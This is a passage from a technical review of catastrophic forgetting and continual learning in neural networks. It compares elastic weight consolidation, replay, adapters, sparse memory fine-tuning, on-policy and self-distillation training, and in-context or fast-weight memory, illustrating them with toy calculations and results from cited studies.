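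They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games. Each game counted for at most 1 point, awarded for playing at human level or better. Agents without EWC never scored above 1 in total, while those with it learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. Besides the penalty, the agents relied on replaying recent experience from a separate store for each game and on a small number of game-specific parameters.

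One check showed that EWC's approximation underestimated how much some weights mattered. The researchers added noise only to weights that, according to the Fisher information, had no effect on the output. This should have been harmless, but it lowered the score about as much as noise spread according to the Fisher estimates.

Another problem is that many programs calculate F using only the slope for the recorded correct answer, instead of averaging over the answers the model might give. This shortcut, called the empirical Fisher, fails when the model is already right. After task A, the two-weight model outputs exactly 1, so the slope for the correct answer is zero. The penalty is therefore also zero, and training on task B ends at (0, 0.5), just as it would without a penalty.

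Classifiers have a milder version of the problem. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that the importance of the final weights for a class contains the factor (p − 1)², where p is the probability the model gives to that class when it is correct. The factor is 0.16 at p = 0.6 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so the examples the model classifies correctly with the most confidence get the least protection. To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the model's output scores while calculating importance, which makes the slopes large for confident correct answers.

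In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) instead divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output slope. If the two-weight model had stopped at an output of 0.99 on task A, each entry of the empirical Fisher would be 0.0001, and the division would restore it to about 1. At an output of exactly 1, the formula gives 0/0, and Wiest's program counts the example as zero. On ImageNet-R, a set of unusual renderings of everyday objects, Wiest's method raised accuracy over EWC by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

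These repairs help, but most of the benefit comes from using some version of the penalty. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, split ten classes of small images into five tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact calculation. Using only 500 old examples for the exact calculation still gave 84.6%. The test was fairly easy, though, because the network had a separate output layer for each task and the correct layer was selected for it.

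Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe adding a new penalty after each task, which pulls the weights towards their values at the end of that task. Huszár shows that with three or more tasks this counts task A twice, because the weights after task B already reflect the pull towards task A. A single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the importance scores added up across tasks, avoids this bias, and the storage it needs doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

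### Moving at right angles

A developer can also restrict the direction in which the weights move. Before each update, orthogonal gradient descent, a method that Hou and colleagues survey, removes the part of the gradient that would change the model's outputs on old examples.

In the two-weight model, this means moving the weights only at right angles to task A's input, (1, 1). At (0.5, 0.5), the slopes for task B are (0.5, 0). The part along (1, 1) is (0.25, 0.25), and subtracting it leaves (0.25, −0.25). A gradient step therefore lowers w1 and raises w2 by the same amount, so their sum stays at 1 and the answer to task A never changes. Training stops at (0, 1), with both tasks solved.

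However, each protected input uses up a direction. After both tasks, (1, 1) and (1, 0) cover every direction in which two weights can move, so the model can't learn anything more. A large network has many more directions but also many more examples to protect. And because its response to an input isn't a simple weighted sum, the safe directions change as the weights move.

### Replay

In the two-weight model, the full-matrix penalty is identical to the loss on task A's single example, so keeping that example and training on it alongside task B would have had the same effect. In a large network, a penalty only roughly approximates the loss on the old data, while replay trains on the data directly.

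Replay also has a counterpart in theories of the brain. In 1995 McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*. In their theory, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex learns general patterns slowly. The hippocampus replays its memories to the neocortex mixed in with other experience, so the neocortex can absorb them gradually without overwriting what it has already learned.

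A different process inspired EWC. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its nerve cells grow stronger and stay enlarged for months, even as it learns other things. When experimenters selectively erase these connections, the mouse loses the skill.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored memories would have to grow with the number of tasks. Developers of language models use it anyway. The amounts vary widely:

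- *DACP* (2025) describes further training of language models to summarise phone conversations. Half of the 50 billion tokens were general web text, included only to prevent forgetting.
- Hou and colleagues report work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which a small share of old data was enough to keep forgetting close to negligible in models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. They also raised the learning rate again at the start of the new training.

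How much replay a model needs presumably depends on how far the new data differ from the old. The choice of examples also matters, since a random sample includes many that the model would have remembered anyway. *When to Review* (2026) uses a method from flashcard programs to schedule each old example separately, so that the model reviews easily forgotten ones when necessary.

### Replay without the old data

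A language model can also generate its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 2 million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1000, in that order. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the old tasks. Mixing these examples into the training eliminated the forgetting.

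The same approach worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta whose original training data are not public. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages that resembled its early training data, such as the start of an essay about Cinderella. Marek and colleagues then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with this loss:

total loss = loss on Verilog + λ × loss on replay text

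The replay loss measured how far the model's predictions had moved from the original model's. Training with this loss almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from another model's public training data.

The choice of replay loss made a large difference. When Marek and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the next word of the other model's data, it forgot more than with no replay. They attribute this to the model having to learn a second unfamiliar body of text on top of Verilog.

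Replay cannot help if the model has no capacity left. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so one with 6 million weights holds at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained such a model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight, before fine-tuning it on Spanish. Even with replay, it lost some English whenever it improved in Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without losing English. This is a problem for developers, who often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run.

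Replaying stored data has drawbacks. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), points out that a model has to rehearse more data as it gains experience. The old data may also be private. A hospital that wanted its diagnostic model to continue learning would have to keep patients' records for as long as the model needed to rehearse them. Generated replay needs no archive, but it does not remove every privacy risk, since language models can reproduce passages they have memorised. It is also likely to protect rare skills poorly, because the model will seldom write examples of them.

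### Progressive networks and adapters

The surest way to protect old weights is to stop changing them. Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add a new network, called a column, for each new task and freeze the earlier columns. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes how connections from the earlier columns let the new one use features they have learned. The frozen columns cannot forget, but they also cannot benefit from later learning. The system also grows with each task. Twenty tasks need twenty columns and, if each column connects to all the earlier ones, 190 sets of connections.

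Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is much cheaper. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

output = (W + BA) × input

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 16, A and B have only 32,000 between them. Together they form an adapter, which a developer can remove or merge permanently into W.

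The two-weight model shows why this distinction matters. Suppose its weights are frozen at (0.5, 0.5) and an adapter trained for task B adds (−0.5, 0). With the adapter on, the model solves task B but outputs 0.5 on task A. Switching the adapter off lets it solve task A again, so the model can still do both tasks as long as someone knows when to switch the adapter on. Merging the adapter into the weights gives (0, 0.5), the same weights as the model that forgot task A.

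Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that an adapter that stays on affects every input. This may help explain why LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA forgot less than models trained with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, but Marek and colleagues found that they learned less and forgot more. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, because Marek and colleagues used the same low rate for every method.

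Right-angled steps solved the two-weight problem, and O'Neill and colleagues tried something similar with adapters. Their overlap penalty pushed the input directions of each new adapter away from those of earlier ones. This reduced overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty, 44.4% without it, and 45.6% when they merged each adapter into the weights. With only three runs of each, these differences are too small to show a benefit.

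The overlap between adapters was tiny even without the penalty, so the penalty had little to remove. It also separates adapters from each other, whereas the method in the two-weight model worked because the step was at right angles to the old input. A new adapter can be at right angles to every earlier adapter and still affect the answers to questions about old facts.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

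Lin and colleagues tried to make each update affect only a few inputs. They trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights in which one layer was a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer finds the keys that best match its input and returns a weighted mixture of their values. It does four of these lookups in parallel, using 32 slots in each, so each token uses only a small part of the memory.

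Even so, training every slot that a new fact touches causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Sparse memory fine-tuning picks out the slots that are specific to the new material:

1. Count how often the current batch of training text reads each slot.
2. Compare this with 1,000 batches of ordinary text, using the score below.
3. Train only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment on facts) and leave everything else frozen.

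score = (slot's share of reads in this batch) × log(1,001 / (number of ordinary batches that read it + 1))

A slot with 1% of the reads scores about 0.046 if only 9 of the 1,000 ordinary batches used it, and zero if all of them did, because the logarithm is then zero.

A fact can occupy a small number of slots. One question asked for the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* (Vienna). Reworded versions of the fact and the question had 169 slots in common, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

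Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. NaturalQuestions scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

The comparison used plain gradient steps for the sparse method and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the other two. This difference does not seem to explain the result. The sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW, and with plain gradient steps the other two forgot less than with AdamW but also learned less.

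That model had its memory layer from the start. Adding one to an existing model has given more modest results. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory to three layers of a model with about 500 million weights and trained it on multiple-choice medical questions:

| Method | Medical questions (new task) | Trivia questions (old knowledge) |
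|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

The sparse method forgot almost nothing, but it gained only about half as much as the others. Gupta and colleagues report only one LoRA setting, so a gentler LoRA run that also stopped at 36.9% might have forgotten less. Lin and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they tried many settings of each method, and the sparse one still offered the best combinations of learning and retention. How the memory is added also matters. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the original parts of the three layers with memory instead of adding memory to them, trivia accuracy fell to between 17.9% and 20.7%.

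### Streams without task boundaries

Most of these experiments divide learning into tasks with a clear start and end. A deployed system may have no such divisions. The users of a coding assistant, for example, might move to a new version of a software library over several months. The remedies differ in how much they depend on knowing where one task stops and the next begins:

| Remedy | While learning | While answering |
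|---|---|---|
| EWC | Must know when to measure importance | Needs no task label |
| Right-angled steps | Must know which old inputs to protect | Needs no task label |
| Replay of stored examples | Needs no boundaries | Needs no task label |
| Self-generated replay | Must know when to freeze a copy of the model | Needs no task label |
| Progressive networks | Must know when to add a column | Must know which column to use |
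| Separate adapters | Must know which adapter to train | Must know which adapter to switch on |
| Merged adapters | Needs no boundaries, but gives little protection | Needs no task label |
| Sparse memory | Needs no boundaries | Needs no task label |

A system can sometimes detect the boundaries between tasks itself. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent kept a simple statistical model of the screen for each game and started a new one when no existing model fitted well. Giving the agent the true label of each game improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, and a gradual switch from one software library to another would be much harder to detect.

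Stored replay handles a continuous stream most easily, because a system can keep a random sample of everything it has seen without dividing it into tasks. Sparse memory fine-tuning also works batch by batch, but Lin and colleagues count the memory reads on ordinary text only once, before the new training starts. A slot that stores a fact learned last week may therefore still look unused, and a later update may overwrite it. Their model still scored above 0.7 out of 1 on the thousand new facts at the end of training, so this was not a severe problem at that scale. Over a much longer stream, the system would probably need to keep updating the counts.

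## Whether learning from one's own outputs reduces forgetting

Penalties, replay and adapters all protect old knowledge by adding something to ordinary training. A simpler proposal is to change where the training text comes from. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that a language model forgets less when it learns from its own outputs than from text written by someone else. Experiments in the second half of 2026 found that this advantage is smaller than it first appeared, and sometimes absent.

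### On-policy and off-policy training

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs. Training is on-policy if the current model produces the outputs it trains on, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere, such as human experts, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example answers, is usually off-policy. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy because it rewards answers the model itself writes.

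*On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where you get feedback on your own play but learn only whether you won. It likens off-policy training to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a beginner will rarely reach.

To measure how far training has moved a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

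KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all possible outputs x

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with a probability of 0.5 each, and after training it answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9. If P is the original model's distribution and Q is the new model's, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. If P and Q are swapped, it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

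Forward KL puts the reference (the original model or a teacher) first, and reverse KL puts the model in training first. Forward KL penalizes a model much more for dropping an answer the reference still gives. If the new model never answered "no", forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be 0.69.

### RL's Razor

Many tasks have more than one right answer, so very different models can solve them equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy reinforcement learning favours the solutions closest to the original model, and that a model forgets less if it stays close.

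A small example shows why reinforcement learning might keep a model close to the original. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.4, B with 0.2 and C with 0.4, and only A and B are right. Rewarding right answers removes C and, ideally, keeps A and B in the same ratio, at 0.67 and 0.33. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all give B would raise B to 1. Both resulting models are always right, but the first is 0.51 nats from the original in reverse KL divergence and the second is 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a standard type of reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

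They tested the claim on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion weights, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Any method forgets less at gentler training settings, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the language models improved on the new task while their scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old abilities, most of all in mathematics.

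To find out what drives forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train about 500 times with each method. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a 4. They then trained it on the digits alone and tested how much it had forgotten about clothing. In one supervised version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In the reinforcement learning version, the network could settle on any correct answers.

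For each measure of change, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in the hidden units' outputs | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, both training methods fell on the same curve. The Fisher-weighted measure, which resembles what elastic weight consolidation penalises, predicted forgetting much less well. Forward KL fit the language model results more loosely, with an R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noisy estimates.

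A correlation like this doesn't show that distance causes forgetting, so the researchers calculated the closest possible set of always-correct labels for the digits and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. When they used the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning as labels, supervised fine-tuning matched that network on both tasks. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the answers a model learns to give than on the algorithm used to train it.

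Reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs and pushes the model away from wrong ones. A further test on the chemistry questions separated these two features. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers to off-policy training did not help much.

### Distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and it usually gives one score for a whole answer. Distillation gives much more detailed feedback by training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for every token. The teacher writes the text in off-policy distillation, while the student writes it in on-policy distillation and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, like a chess coach who grades every move you make.

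Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to repair a damaged model. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, and began with Qwen3-8B, an open model that already followed instructions well:

| Stage | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
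| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The original model generated the answers in the chat data, so the third row is a form of self-generated replay. In the last stage, the original model served as the teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. This restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions, and accuracy on the documents also rose.

The stored chat answers only partly protected the model's ability to follow instructions, whatever the mix of documents and chat, and even training on the chat answers alone reduced it. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a set of answers it had generated beforehand, its ability to follow instructions fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each small batch differs slightly from the model's true probabilities and so moves the weights a little. After that, the stored answers come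 from an earlier version of the model, and the training has become off-policy.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

A developer may have expert demonstrations but neither a reward nor a better model to act as teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both student and teacher. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), works as follows:

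1. Take a question and an expert's answer to it.
2. Give the model only the question and let it write an answer. This is the student.
3. Give a second copy the question, the expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. This copy is the teacher. Calculate its probabilities for each next token of the student's answer.
4. Take a gradient step that moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
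5. Move the teacher's weights 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's, so that the teacher improves too, but smoothly.

The method relies on a language model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The model with the demonstration in its prompt, which serves as the teacher, also stayed fairly close to the original model, at a distance of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

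In the main experiments, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one new skill at a time. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on the new skill and the second is the average on six older benchmarks, both in percent:

| Method | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
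| The same, then Thinking Machines' repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

These settings were chosen because they did best on each new skill, which may favour high learning rates. But SDFT also gave the best combinations of learning and retention across the settings the researchers tried. When one model learned all three skills in sequence, SDFT kept the earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning lost each skill once training moved on to the next.

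SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took about four times as long, because the student has to write new answers throughout training. It also depends on a capable model. A model with 3 billion weights used the demonstrations so poorly that SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the science questions. SDFT did 4 points better than supervised fine-tuning with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. The student sometimes learned odd patterns from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

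### Evidence against a general advantage

O'Neill and colleagues compared training methods in their twenty-fact study, in which a model learned invented facts one at a time. After the last fact, it scored as follows on questions about the first nineteen:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
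| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

All three kinds of distillation used the prompts from the varied examples, and the teacher was the current model with the new fact in its prompt. On-policy distillation did at least twice as well as off-policy distillation, but supervised fine-tuning on well-made examples beat both.

These final scores don't separate forgetting from poor initial learning. A related experiment tested fifteen combinations of data, method and type of update. When a combination left the model able to recite a new fact but not use it, the model also tended to retain less after twenty facts (a rank correlation of −0.68). Part of distillation's disadvantage may therefore come from poorer initial learning.

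Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget a good deal. *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* (Wolfe) describes a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues in which a model learned seven image-and-text tasks in sequence. With reinforcement learning, it ended up about as accurate as a model trained on all seven together. But the datasets were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material before. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five image-and-text tasks released in 2025, including navigation and financial charts. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 70.1% just after each task was learned to 55.9% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

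Luo and colleagues also dispute that a model's distance from the original on the new task reliably predicts forgetting. Forgetting depends directly on how far the model's behaviour moves on old tasks, and distance on the new task reflects this only if the tasks are similar enough. In the two-weight model, which is an extreme case, training on task B can end at (0, 0.5), which spoils the answer to task A, or at (0, 1), which preserves it. Both solutions output 0 on task B, so they are equally far from the original model on that task.

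In the experiments, a penalty on new-task distance reduced learning at all three model sizes and did not consistently raise final accuracy. A method related to elastic weight consolidation worked better. It discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and its final accuracy was 67.3%.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) most directly challenges the claim that learning from one's own outputs reduces forgetting. It points out that comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change several things at once. The researchers distilled models with 8 billion weights into models with 1 billion, and separately varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the direction of KL and the learning rate. Average scores on seven older benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001,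 but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. Who wrote the text made little difference, and in a finer test on arithmetic puzzles, the off-policy students, which learned from the teacher's text, usually forgot slightly less.

The one clear benefit of training students on their own outputs was that they were 10% to 15% more accurate on a harder version of the puzzles. The students had at most 1.5 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

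Self-distillation can also damage an ability the model already has. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models that reason at length before answering. The teacher was given a full solution to each mathematics problem. All five models lost accuracy on competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. When it learned instead from a larger teacher without the solutions, it rose to 39.2%, so on-policy training alone did not cause the decline.

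Kaur and colleagues trace the damage to the loss of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come just before a model checks or revises its reasoning. A teacher that already has the solution gives these words a low probability, so the student learns to avoid them. But the student doesn't have the solution and still needs to catch its own mistakes.

### Skills, facts and distance

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between skills and facts. SDFT's original model could already solve 30% to 43% of the problems in each new skill, so it could build on its own answers. The model in the twenty-fact study began at 4%, and most of the facts contradicted what it had learned before. Thinking Machines says reinforcement learning cannot teach new knowledge well because it mainly changes how likely a model is to do things it can already do.

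But self-distillation can teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model on articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. With SDFT, the model answered 89% of questions completely correctly, compared with 80% with supervised fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. The teacher saw both the article and a worked answer, and when it saw only the article, accuracy was 75%. O'Neill and colleagues gave their teacher only the fact itself, which may help explain why distillation did worse in their study. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the disaster articles together and did not test whether later facts displaced earlier ones.

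Forgetting also depends on how well the training examples suit the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Qwen3 model and a Gemma model that both learned from demonstrations by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 model forgot much less, and on one difficult science benchmark it even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews other work from the same year, which found that supervised fine-tuning causes less forgetting if its examples are close to what the model would have written.

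Piskorz and colleagues' result therefore contradicts *RL's Razor* less than it seems to. Their on-policy and off-policy students had the same teacher, so they were learning to give much the same answers. *RL's Razor* would predict similar forgetting in that case, just as supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning led to forgetting that matched that network's. The learning rate alone cannot explain the original advantage of reinforcement learning either, because Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tried a range of rates for both methods, starting at 0.00001.

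In the twenty-fact study, varied examples moved the weights less than repeated statements did, which may also explain part of their benefit. The evidence suggests that on-policy training reduces forgetting mainly because it tends to keep a model close to where it started. Well-matched examples and a low learning rate can have much the same effect with less computation.

### When the model has to change its mind

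Staying close to the original model is a disadvantage when the original model is wrong. If the original model gives the right answer with probability p, any model that always gives that answer has a reverse KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the original. This minimum is 0.51 nats for p = 0.6 and 9.2 nats for p = 0.0001. At p = 0.0001, reinforcement learning would also be hard to start, since the model would write the right answer only about once in 10,000 attempts.

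An explicit penalty on distance makes this worse. Suppose training maximises the reward minus β times the reverse KL from the old model. The best solution then has a known form, which Shenfeld and colleagues also use to derive SDFT:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the total is 1

If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, and β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 148. A starting probability of 0.4 rises to 0.99. A starting probability of 0.0001 rises only to about 0.015, and the model still gives the outdated answer more than 98% of the time.

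SDFT has no fixed penalty of this kind, because its teacher changes during training, but it still had trouble with large changes in behaviour. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to turn a model that answered directly into one that wrote out its reasoning first.

A developer can instead make the large change with supervised fine-tuning and then repair the side effects with on-policy distillation, as Thinking Machines did. The teacher in the repair stage is the old model, which still gives the outdated answer. If the repair prompts cover that subject, distillation will tend to bring the old answer back, so the developer has to know which subjects to leave out of the prompts.

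## Storing new knowledge in weights, in context or in outside memory

A developer can correct a model's outdated answer without retraining it, by putting the correction in the text the model reads before it answers or in a file the model searches when it needs to. Both options leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot erase what is stored there. But they have other problems, and researchers disagree about how much a system can learn this way.

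### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose a company replaces one software library with another and wants its coding assistant to account for the change. Fine-tuning puts the change in the weights, where it can influence any answer without a lookup. Adding a sentence to the standing instructions puts the change in the context, which is all the text the model reads before it responds. The model can use the sentence immediately but has to reread it in every conversation, and even the leading models can read only about a million tokens at once.

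The third place is an outside memory, such as a database or a folder of notes. The model searches it and copies what it finds into the context. When the documents are fixed, developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An agent that can also write to this memory can build up lessons from its own work.

A frozen model can learn a good deal within its context. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's score rose to 99.9% when an adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. The weights were the same in both tests, and only the information carried forward differed. Even in the standard set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6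 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

On Continual Learning Bench, leaving an agent's history in its context worked better than using dedicated memory products, according to a summary in An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). The benchmark, by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, runs each sequence of tasks with and without the agent's history and counts the difference in performance as learning.

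### Weights that change while the model reads

Some designs fall between context and ordinary weights. These models have fast weights, which change while the model processes a text, alongside slow weights that stay fixed. Adjusting weights during use in this way is called test-time training.

Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google introduced at the end of 2024, has a memory that is itself a small neural network. For each token, the slow weights produce a key and a value. The memory should return the value when it receives the key, and its loss is the squared difference between what it returns and the value. It then takes a modified gradient step:

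change = η × previous change − θ × slope

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + change

A token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient and so a large change to the memory. θ controls how strongly the memory responds to the current token, η how much of the previous change carries over, and α how quickly old content fades. The model recalculates all three for each token.

If a memory has a single weight of 2 and receives a key of 3 and a value of 9, the slope is −18, as in the toy network that introduced gradient steps. With θ = 0.01, α = 0.01 and no previous change, the change is 0.18 and the new weight is 0.99 × 2 + 0.18 = 2.16. For the same key, the memory then returns 6.48 instead of 6. If the memory predicts the next token perfectly, the slope is zero, but with η = 0.5 half of the last change carries over and the weight still rises to about 2.23. A surprising token therefore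 keeps changing the memory for some time after the model has read it.

Nested Learning, which Google researchers presented in 2025, generalises this idea. It treats a model as a set of nested learning processes, each updating at its own rate. Their model Hope builds on Titans and adds memory blocks that change at different speeds. A fast block can adapt to the current conversation, while a slow one retains information for longer because it changes less often. This would replace the sharp division between context and weights with a range of memories.

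Fast weights are still weights, so they can lose what they store. In Titans, α makes old content fade by design, and new content can also overwrite it. How long the learning lasts also depends on when the system resets its fast weights. If it resets them after every text, nothing carries over to the next.

### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares methods that store new knowledge in different places. All but one of its experiments use only Qwen3-8B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model goes through a fixed series of stages, and between stages each method can make any changes that fit within the same computing budget. After each stage, the researchers test the model on all the stages and use the scores to calculate backward and forward transfer.

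| Method | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Instructions | Rewrites the prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | Instructions | Adds, keeps or drops entries in a written playbook |
| SFT | All weights | Trains on correct answers (supervised fine-tuning) |
| SDFT | All weights | Uses self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as teacher |
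| GRPO | All weights | Compares several of the model's answers to each question and reinforces the better ones |
| SDPO | All weights | Trains the model to prefer its own high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones |
| Cartridges | An added block of internal state | Condenses study material into the equivalent of a 2,048-token prefix |
| In-place TTT | Fast weights | Adapts to each input, then resets |

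In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised finance accuracy by almost 40% during the finance stage but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed much the same pattern, but a little less severe. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. Cartridges and in-place TTT were less volatile than the prompt methods but did not steadily improve.

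GEPA's losses may be easier to prevent than they look. Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could ruin the finance score without any loss of financial knowledge. A developer could keep a separate prompt for each task and switch between them, as with separate adapters, if the system can identify the task.

The second experiment tested a slow shift in the data. The model read a company's annual report and had to predict whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order, and after each year the researchers tested it on past and future years. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting future years. GRPO reinforces whichever answers earn a reward, and here the reward was mostly noise, because a sensible reading of a report counts as wrong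 if the whole market happens to fall.

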